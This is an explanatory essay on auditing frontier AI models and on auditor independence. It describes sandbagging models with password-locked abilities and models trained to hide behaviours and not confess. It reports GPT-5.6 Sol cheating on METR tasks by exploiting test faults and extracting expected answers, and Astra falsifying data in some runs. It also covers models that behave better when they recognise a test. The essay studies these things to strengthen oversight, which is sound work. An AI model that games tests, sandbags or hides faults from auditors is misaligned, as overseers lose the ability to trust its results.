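A small test can easily miss a rare fault. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which the model continued 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees' earlier work. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, or 0.063%. A tester who had tried only 1,000 of these tasks, chosen at random, would have had about a 53% chance of seeing no serious flags.

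Small changes in the wording of instructions can also affect how often a model misbehaves. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises inside a simulation and counted how often it attacked targets outside the exercise. Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. A developer who tested only with careful instructions would badly underestimate the risk from customers who write vague ones.

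### What each kind of access adds

An auditor who can only send requests and read answers has to rely on tests like these. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that no finite number of requests can guarantee anything about the model without further assumptions. They distinguish four kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can do with it |
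|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Run sets of tests; try by hand to make the model misbehave |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | See how close the model came to a different answer, and use this to guide further attacks |
| White-box | Weights, internal signals and the ability to retrain the model | Calculate attacks; study how the model represents ideas; bring out hidden abilities |
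| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Trace faults to their causes; test what the developer has not |

White-box access makes the search for failures much more efficient. The auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the answer, and follow the changes that bring the model closer to failing. With black-box access she mostly has to guess. This calculation is harder with language than with images, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount as a pixel can, but researchers have found workable approximations. Some of the inputs these methods find look like nonsense, so a person testing the model by hand would almost never try them.

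If the auditor can also retrain the model, she can tell whether it is withholding knowledge or lacks it. Brief retraining is enough to undo most safety training, so a model that then explains something dangerous must have already contained most of that knowledge. If the model still can't explain it after much longer retraining, like the models O'Brien and colleagues trained on data with dangerous biology filtered out, it probably never learned the subject.

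A model's internal signals can sometimes provide evidence that a fault is absent, which is very hard to get from its outputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor could compare its answers to conservatives and liberals for weeks without being sure. If she found no trace of the user's politics anywhere in the model's internal signals, she would have a much better reason to believe that it doesn't adjust its answers to them. This evidence is only as good as the tools for reading those signals, and nobody can yet read a whole frontier model.

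Documents and data also help the auditor find problems and choose tests. If documents show that the developer hired an unrepresentative group to rate answers, the auditor knows which biases to look for. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. The developer's own test results also save the auditor from using her limited time to repeat its tests.

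*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) disagrees that auditors should always have all this, and argues that black-box access to the finished system is the necessary minimum. Black-box tests work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. But the paper also claims that their results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, which is not true of a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

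Casper and colleagues think developers can keep the weights on their own servers and still give auditors deep access. For example, auditors could run their own analyses through a controlled connection or work in a secure room at the company. Experiments are needed to show what auditors would find with such access.

### Auditors against planted flaws

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a secret fault and another group tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a game Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting faults in its scoring. The result is encouraging, but one model and four teams are little evidence of how often auditors would succeed in general. The game also did not test auditors on a model without a fault.

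*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a harder problem by including innocent models. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, performing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three were honest, but the team could add harmless quirks, such as using too many double negatives, to any of the five models to confuse the auditors.

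A team of three or four auditors first had 160 hours of working time between them. They could question the models and examine their internal signals, but not retrain them. They judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three honest models.

In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could train the models on a few correct answers. They found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still judged only two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than guessing. False accusations would be a serious problem in a real audit, because a regulator might delay a harmless product or learn to ignore the auditor's warnings.

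In the second phase, training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved honest models too, so it was a poor way to identify which models were sandbagging. But it is very useful to an auditor who wants to know how much a model could help with a cyberattack, because she can train the model briefly and measure the result without knowing whether it was hiding its ability. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this now, though they warn that their password-controlled models may be easier to restore than a model that started sandbagging on its own.

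Games with human auditors are slow, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built an automated auditor and a much larger set of targets. They trained 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, into an existing open-weight model. They trained in each behaviour in four ways, making 56 models, and trained all of these not to confess.

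The automated auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with each target and, in most versions of the experiment, use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

| What the automated auditor could use besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
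| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the target to continue, with a second model writing many examples | 58.0% |
| The target's predictions of what a user would write, with a second model's help | 53.2% |
| Answers that the auditor began and the target finished, with a second model's help | 51.6% |
| Conversations recorded by Petri, an existing auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to internal signals meant to make the target more honest | 22.3% |

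These rates are low, especially since a real auditor can't submit ten different verdicts and be judged on the best one. They also varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the targets. The auditor's average success rate across the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

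The best tools needed only black-box access, which also seems to contradict Casper and colleagues. Tools that read or changed internal signals helped somewhat with the easiest targets, but on average they made the auditor slightly worse at finding faults in models with the stronger training against confessing. The attempt to make models more honest backfired because they often admitted to faults they did not have, which the auditor wasted time investigating.

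But the auditor in this experiment could not retrain the targets, the method that worked best for Taylor and colleagues. It also used its tools badly. In two-thirds of the runs where it could ask a target to continue raw text without help from a second model, it never did so. Access is clearly not enough if the auditor doesn't know how to use it. A more capable agent would probably do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of supporting software may matter less as agents improve.

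Automated auditors have other weaknesses. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that existing automated auditors often refuse to play a malicious user, or fail to get the model they are testing to do harmful work, which makes the model look safer than it is. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that automated auditors' results can depend on the context they receive. An auditor who uses them should therefore check them on models with known faults before trusting them to clear a new one.

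### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Researchers usually create it with a short burst of extra training on one subject, which changes a small and recognisable part of the model. A fault that develops over months of ordinary training may be spread much more widely. Auditors in these experiments also know what kind of flaw to look for, while a real auditor doesn't know whether the model has a hidden loyalty, a habit of cheating or nothing wrong at all.

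Some planted flaws are harder to find, however. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models specifically to fool auditors, as a malicious developer might. The models did not have to reason about hiding their ability, so auditors could not catch them by reading their reasoning. A model that worked out for itself that it should do badly in a test might write that reasoning down, at least for now.

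So the success rates in these games could overstate or understate how often an auditor would find a natural fault. The games are more useful for comparing methods. They give good reason to prefer an auditor who can retrain the model, and to distrust a tool that has succeeded on only one kind of target.

### Models that recognise tests

Models can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Developers now report how often a model's written reasoning mentions that the model may be in a test. They call such mentions verbalized evaluation awareness.

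The figures vary with the test. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed such awareness 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports roughly 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one of Anthropic's alignment evaluations. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5, it found significantly more such awareness than in earlier models.

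The highest figures come from outside evaluators. Apollo Research put Astra in six artificial situations that offered opportunities for deception or sabotage. It had three days and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. References to being tested appeared in Astra's reasoning in 50.6% of cases at its highest reasoning setting and 41.1% at the second-highest, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at that second setting.

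Apollo saw little misbehaviour. In a simulated research task, for example, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that, because the model was so aware of being tested and the time for testing was so short, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. Apollo was honest about this, but the result does not help a government decide whether to allow a release.

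Tests can still be informative when a model recognises half of them as tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half the tests at random, the evaluator will measure 1%, which is half the true rate but still alarming. But recognition is unlikely to be random. The most dangerous situations are the hardest to stage convincingly, so a model may recognise nearly all of the tests that matter most.

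A model's written reasoning also shows only part of its awareness that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings about Claude Mythos Preview, reports that researchers examined the model's internal signals and found signs of this awareness in about 29% of test conversations. In 6.5% of individual turns, they found internal signs of awareness that did not appear in the text, while the text mentioned a test in only 1.1%. Someone who read only the text would therefore have missed about six in seven turns with clear awareness. Anthropic also found significant awareness in the later Mythos 5, which did not always put it into words either.

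It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes what models do. Anthropic saw only modest effects on behaviour in Claude Opus 4.8 but called the trend worth watching. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the earlier Opus 4.6 cooperated somewhat more often with harmful instructions when researchers suppressed its internal signals associated with being tested. This could mean that customers see worse behaviour than testers do, or that wondering about a test helps the model recognise a suspicious request, which would also help in real use.

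Researchers disagree about whether voicing awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that it had little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved in tests. Aranguri and Bloom, however, found that it made the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. Bharadwaj and Kirk tracked awareness across the published snapshots of OLMo 3. It was negligible throughout pretraining, rose when the model learned from example answers, fell when it learned from people's preferences, and rose again when it practised automatically scored tasks. The problem is therefore likely to grow as developers do more training on such tasks.

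Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, as OpenAI did by building its simulation from real work. When another model compared each simulated continuation with the original, it mistook Astra's for the original 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced awareness of being tested, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it more likely that Astra really is better behaved, but either model may have recognized a test without saying so. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI accepts that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

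### Three scores for one model

METR had a different problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure the ability of GPT-5.6 Sol. It uses the 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

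Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same setup. Sometimes it exploited a fault in the test to learn what the hidden checks were, and once it extracted source code containing the expected answer. Sol's score varied widely depending on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
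| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR usually counts cheating as failure because the model did not do the task, but the model might have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success measures an ability that would matter to anyone worried about hacking, though not the ability the tasks were meant to measure. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so it was not a neutral choice. The upper end of the resulting interval is about five and a half years of work at 40 hours a week.

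METR would not call any of the three a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because OpenAI had shared other test scores and the model did not seem far beyond the general trend. This was reasonable, but METR relied partly on OpenAI's own figures for a conclusion that its independent tests were supposed to support.

METR found Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring because the misbehaviour was fairly obvious, and OpenAI had detected incidents inside the company and reported them to METR. This suggested that OpenAI would probably notice something worse. METR warned that it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since training could have taught that model to avoid detection. It added that ordinary tests before release cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the company's systems.

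Astra came out about ten weeks later. It had roughly half as many serious flags as Sol, but its outputs showed awareness of being tested more than three times as often. OpenAI attributes the drop in flags to better training, and it may well be right. But by METR's reasoning, fewer visible faults are reassuring only if someone can show that the remaining ones are not better hidden.

### Why tests can show danger but not safety

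Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that current methods cannot overcome this difficulty. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They criticise safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use) that rest mainly on a model's failure to do something dangerous in tests.

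A model that breaks into a computer during a test clearly has the ability, but a model that fails may also have it if the testers didn't find the right way to bring it out. In one evaluation, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. A safety case based on the first result would have been badly wrong, even though the testers reported that result correctly.

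Developers also hope to see warning signs before a dangerous ability appears, such as success at easier versions of the same task. Barnett and Thiergart say this is not guaranteed, because the easier ability and the dangerous one might appear together, or so close together that no scheduled test falls between them.

They are most pessimistic about models that might act against their developers' wishes. To rule out misuse, testers only need to be better than attackers at finding what the model can do. This is possible in principle, because a company can give testers an unprotected version that attackers can't get unless someone steals it. A model acting on its own, however, might use abilities that no person has discovered. Testers can give it a chance to misbehave and see whether it does, but good behaviour is weak evidence if the model recognised the test.

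Retraining solves only part of this problem. Taylor and colleagues showed that one correct answer can bring out a hidden ability, but someone has to know that answer. Barnett and Thiergart observed a year earlier that people can't write training examples of a kind of attack they haven't thought of.

Their argument is convincing against anyone who treats a passed test as proof of safety, but it also applies to most supporters of trustworthy design. The main evidence that filtering leaves a model ignorant of dangerous biology is that the model fails biology tests, even after retraining. A builder can avoid this problem only by proving what a system will do or by understanding it well enough to predict its failures, and nobody can yet do either for a frontier model.

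Supporters of auditing can reply, in part, that an audit like the one Brundage and colleagues propose also covers the company's safeguards and conduct. There is a definite answer to whether anyone reads the monitor's warnings, for example. A record of last month's incidents also doesn't change because an auditor is reading it, though the company may have altered it.

Safeguards can make a small failure rate much smaller. Suppose an agent tries to delete files without permission in 0.03% of tasks, and a separate filter misses 1% of these attempts. If the two fail independently, about three tasks in a million end in a deletion, so a billion tasks would produce 3,000 deletions instead of 300,000. But if the situations that confuse the agent also confuse the filter, the filter may barely help. The auditor would have to test the two together and would again face the limits of clean tests.

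This reply therefore works well against carelessness and dishonesty, but poorly against a fault that nobody at the company knows about. METR's review of Sol supports both points. METR could reach a useful conclusion about how OpenAI detects and reports misbehaviour, but could not give a reliable figure for what the model could do.

### What result would move each side

The experiments so far are too small to settle whether an auditor can find what is wrong with a model. Taylor and colleagues tested one team on ten models, five of them in an easier practice game, and say they can't estimate a detection rate from the results. The experiments are also limited because the flaws were planted.

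Developers could address both problems with saved copies of older models. They often discover a serious fault only after a model has been in use for months. They could give auditors a copy from before the discovery, mixed with copies of models that long use had shown to be sound, and see which faults the auditors found. The auditors must not have heard about the faults already, so developers would have to use faults they had not made public.

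Those who want to fund trustworthy design should reconsider if auditors do well in such a trial. If the auditors found the fault in each of 60 faulty models, the rule for clean tests would give 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in twenty faults of that kind. They would also have to clear most of the sound models, since an auditor who flagged every model would catch all the faulty ones too. Barnett and Thiergart might still object that the next model could hide its faults better. They would have more reason to change their minds if someone correctly predicted, from a frontier model's internal workings, failures that no test had shown, as Gao and colleagues did with their small sparse models.

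Supporters of auditing should lose confidence if well-staffed teams, given months and permission to retrain the models, did no better than chance in the same trial. They should also lose confidence if a model passed a deep audit and then caused serious harm of a kind the auditors had specifically looked for. In either case there would still be a reason to audit companies' conduct, but much less reason to have scarce researchers search finished models for hidden faults.

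## Can auditors stay independent, and do audits change conduct?

An audit of a company's conduct is useful only if the auditor reports what she finds and the company has to act on it. Neither is certain when the company decides whether she can come back.

### How a company can influence its auditor

A developer can influence an audit without telling the auditor what to write. It chooses the auditor and can pass over anyone known for harsh reports. It pays her or, if she takes no fee, gives her access to something she can't get elsewhere, such as an unreleased model. During the audit, it decides which files she sees, which employees she meets and how long she stays. Afterward, it decides whether to invite her again.

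An auditor who knows this has a reason to describe an ambiguous finding mildly, even if nobody threatens her. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's register of auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit they watch what they say because they hope the companies will let them back in. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian imagines an auditor asking, "Is my business going to dry up?" after writing an unfavourable report.

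Refusing fees removes only part of the pressure on auditors. The evaluator who told California senators about "soft pressure" works at METR, which takes no fees. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes a METR disclosure that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. METR also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company employees. These disclosures help readers judge METR's reports, but METR still depends on access.

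The companies' bargaining power is clearest in how little time they give evaluators. AEF-1, a standard several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five before releasing Astra. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit, then got only four. It could have refused, but OpenAI would have been free to release the model without the evaluation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms".

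A commercial auditor may risk losing other business with the company it audits. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is evaluating Anthropic, and Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to other businesses. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, according to CNBC. Accenture could lose the larger promotional relationship if the report is harsh.

Some precautions against leaks make evaluators more dependent on the companies they review. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the companies and evaluators discussed stopping anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but an evaluator limited to one company would have no other laboratory's work to rely on if that company were displeased.

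Personal ties are hard to avoid because the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces connections among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group that publishes AEF-1. He finds that the same people sit on several boards, much of the money comes from the same charitable circles, and some senior staff used to work for AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess.

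These ties give evaluators reasons to be lenient, but they do not prove that any evaluator has been. METR's published findings about the Hugging Face attack embarrassed OpenAI. Still, readers cannot tell how many criticisms an evaluator softened or left out.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company can also affect an audit through its own employees. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which Balesni had also worked on.

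The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes the events before the dismissals. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in several researchers, including these three, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher whom METR had hired to help with the Hugging Face investigation. Some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

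OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders say they found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in public, and that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR each of the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

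The researchers say these reasons are a pretext. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak says OpenAI gave him only one reason, verbally, which was how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job." The three had been arguing inside OpenAI against new model designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning, and Korbak believes he was fired for this.

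Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had needed access for earlier work, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year before, and reported herself when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI's spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not the problem, but did not publicly explain what was.

Nobody outside OpenAI has seen enough evidence to settle this. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but those outsiders were judging by OpenAI's past record. A company may reasonably dismiss someone who leaks the design of its main product, and it may have good legal reasons for saying little afterwards.

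The effect on auditing depends less on who is right than on what the remaining employees believe. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. If so, even an auditor with excellent access will learn less, because staff will tell her only what is already in the files. Korbak wants written rules on how employees may deal with auditors. These would also help OpenAI, which could cite a specific rule if it accused someone of a violation again.

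Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR. OpenAI did not, and METR was among the four assessors it announced in November. That month, California's expert panel recommended extending the state's safeguards for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters.

### What happened when economists changed who paid the auditors

Finding out how much a conflict of interest distorts audit reports requires independently measuring what the auditors were supposed to measure. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did this with factories in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

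Gujarat required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure the pollution in their air and waste water. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, but the auditor reported to the state's pollution board, which could penalise or close a factory that broke the limits.

The economists worked with the board on a two-year trial with 473 factories. They randomly chose about half to follow new rules, while the rest hired auditors as before. Under the new rules, each factory was randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a common pool. Technical staff later repeated the measurements at some of the factories without warning the auditors. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

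Under the old rules, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit, whatever the actual level. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met a limit.

Some auditors worked under both sets of rules during the trial. They reported more truthfully for factories the trial assigned to them than for factories that hired them directly, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

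Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report because the board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The trial introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat checks together, so it could not show which change mattered most. A government that adopted only central payment could not count on the same results.

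### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat trial is good evidence that auditors who depend on their clients may write false reports, and that the same people can become more honest when that dependence ends. AI evaluators may have stronger principles or more public attention than the Gujarat auditors had, but METR, which has both, still describes pressure to keep companies happy.

Repeat checks are harder to transfer to AI audits. Two competent technicians who sample the same chimney under the same conditions should get similar results. But METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending only on how it counted cheating. So if a second AI auditor disagreed with the first, the first might have been lenient or made a different but defensible choice.

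An overseer could address part of this problem by keeping a copy of the exact model version and having a second team rerun some of the tests with the same scoring. This would expose invented or omitted results but not an auditor who had deliberately chosen easy tests, so the overseer would also need experts to judge the choice of tests.

If checks on auditors are unreliable, penalties must be large to deter leniency on their own. Suppose a lenient report earns an auditor $2 million in future work. If the overseer repeats one audit in five, and a repeat exposes leniency half the time, a lenient auditor has a 10% chance of being caught. The auditor would have to lose more than $20 million when caught for honesty to be more profitable. Few evaluators could pay that much, though losing a licence might cost a large firm more. If the audited company has no say in who gets the future work, the $2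 million reward disappears, and much less reliable checks can be enough.

Random assignment can work with few auditors. If only two organisations can test for help with biological weapons, choosing between them by coin toss still prevents the company from rewarding one for leniency. The harder problem is that most AI developers can still refuse an auditor and no law limits how dangerous a model may be, whereas Gujarat's factories had to admit an auditor and meet a legal limit.

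### Bond ratings before 2008

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of bond ratings. Rating agencies estimate how likely a bond is to be repaid, and many pension funds are allowed to buy only highly rated bonds. Investors once paid for the ratings, but from the 1970s the agencies increasingly charged the sellers of bonds instead.

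In the years before the financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans together and sold shares in the repayments. A bank could show its plan to several rating agencies, learn roughly what rating each would give, and hire the most generous. An agency that insisted on a stricter rating could lose the deal, and a few banks arranged most of the deals.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which the US Congress set up, found that the rating agency Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83% of them.

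The agencies' failures also came from their mathematical models, which gave too little weight to the possibility that house prices would fall across the whole country. Even an agency with no conflict of interest could therefore have made serious mistakes. An independent AI auditor could likewise give an honest but mistaken verdict if her tests missed a fault.

Congress nearly adopted a remedy similar to Gujarat's. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities of this kind. The final law replaced this with a study, and the financial regulator never set up the board. A proposal to assign auditors to AI companies would likely face similar resistance, because the companies that strict auditing would hurt most also have the most money for lobbying.

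### The board that inspects company auditors

In 2000 the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Andersen soon followed.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies still pay their own auditors, but a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers whose figures are being checked, now hires them. The auditor may not sell the company most kinds of consulting. The partner in charge must hand over the audit after five years, and a firm cannot audit a company whose new finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm in the previous year.

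The same law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Brundage and colleagues want to copy for AI. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose particular audits, read the working papers and check whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. Fees from listed companies and brokers fund the board, so it doesn't depend on the auditors' goodwill.

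*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) tests whether these inspections help. Some foreign governments refused to let the board inspect auditors in their countries, even though those auditors' clients sold shares in the United States. Auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but it agrees with the results from Gujarat.

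The repair is far from complete. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence in 46% of the audits they examined. The inspectors choose many audits that look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Inspectors can also be influenced. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after senior staff used secret lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. They got the lists through former board employees who had left to join KPMG and a board employee who hoped to join.

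### What the evaluators asked for

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on how companies should treat them. More than 200 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations eventually signed, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

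The signatories want every frontier developer to embed evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment or reward should depend on the findings. Evaluators should have full editorial control and disclose their methods, access and terms of work. Each company should admit several organisations, give them the same access as its own safety staff, and let them say publicly where they disagree.

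The ban on other business appears to exclude Accenture, whose appointment Anthropic had just announced. Using several evaluators is another good safeguard, because an evaluator who softens a finding risks embarrassment if another reports it plainly. This works best if their tasks overlap, but OpenAI's four projects are separate.

But the reward that evaluators describe most often is another invitation, which no contract needs to mention. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes this as one of several gaps in AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard. He also objects that its employment check misses people who recently worked for the company or have a job offer from it, and that it doesn't require evaluators' donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies. He gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator assessing a company run by his sister, who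 offers him a job at four times his salary during the evaluation.

The Forum could close some of these gaps by asking more questions, but it cannot make a company invite back an evaluator it dislikes. That would take a law, or at least a multi-year contract that the company could not end because of a bad report.

### Which remedies would help

Financial dependence is the easiest kind to reduce. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, because charitable donations are unpredictable and too small. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, would gather the first contributions. An evaluator paid from such a fund could offend one company without losing her income. She might still hesitate to offend all of them, for example by reporting that a training method they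 share is dangerous, so neither the companies nor their association should choose who gets the money.

Donations have grown since evaluators became prominent. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. This makes METR less likely to need any company's money, though smaller evaluators may still need it. Even well-funded evaluators depend on companies for access.

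If the state assigned auditors, as California's panel suggests it consider, companies would lose that control too. The law would have to give the auditors a right to enter and to see what they need. Otherwise a company could admit them but allow them only four days and a few documents. The state would also have to address companies' fears about rivals, perhaps by requiring a delay before auditors move between companies and withholding details of model design unless auditors can show that they need them.

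Cooling-off periods, during which people may not move between auditor and company, have greater drawbacks in AI than in accounting. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. A rule that excluded everyone who had worked for a frontier developer in the past five years would remove many of the people who know where to look for problems. An auditor's next job threatens her independence more than her last one, because she can still influence whether she gets it. A sensible rule would require her to report any job offer at once, leave the audit if she wanted to consider it, and wait a year after her work on the audit ended before joining the company. This would deter some applicants, since AI companies pay far more than non-profits.

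A right to publish lets readers and other experts see whether an auditor showed courage, although it cannot make her courageous. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. For the most dangerous tests, such as those on pathogens, a public body would have to judge the work in private.

Someone also has to decide who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House Accord requires independent assessment but doesn't define independence or say how to handle conflicts of interest. She heads a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but she is right about the accord. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, call for mandatory audits by professionals who follow set standards under government supervision. A House bill from July 2026 would have the Commerce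 Department accredit the auditors, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*.

Such a body would have to stop auditors from reviewing their own work, which they can easily end up doing even with good intentions. Farley and Lansang imagine an auditor who discovers that an insurer's software overcharges some districts because its accident data are old. She draws up a plan, adds new controls to the company's systems and checks them in later audits. She then has an interest in finding that her controls work. Desai warns about this situation, and Sarbanes-Oxley largely forbids it in accounting.

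Having the state assign auditors and give them a legal right of access would do the most good, because it addresses the pressure that evaluators describe. The next priority should be inspecting the auditors, since an assigned auditor with a guaranteed income could become lazy. A common fund is worth having even if neither happens, but companies would still control access.

### When New York City required audits

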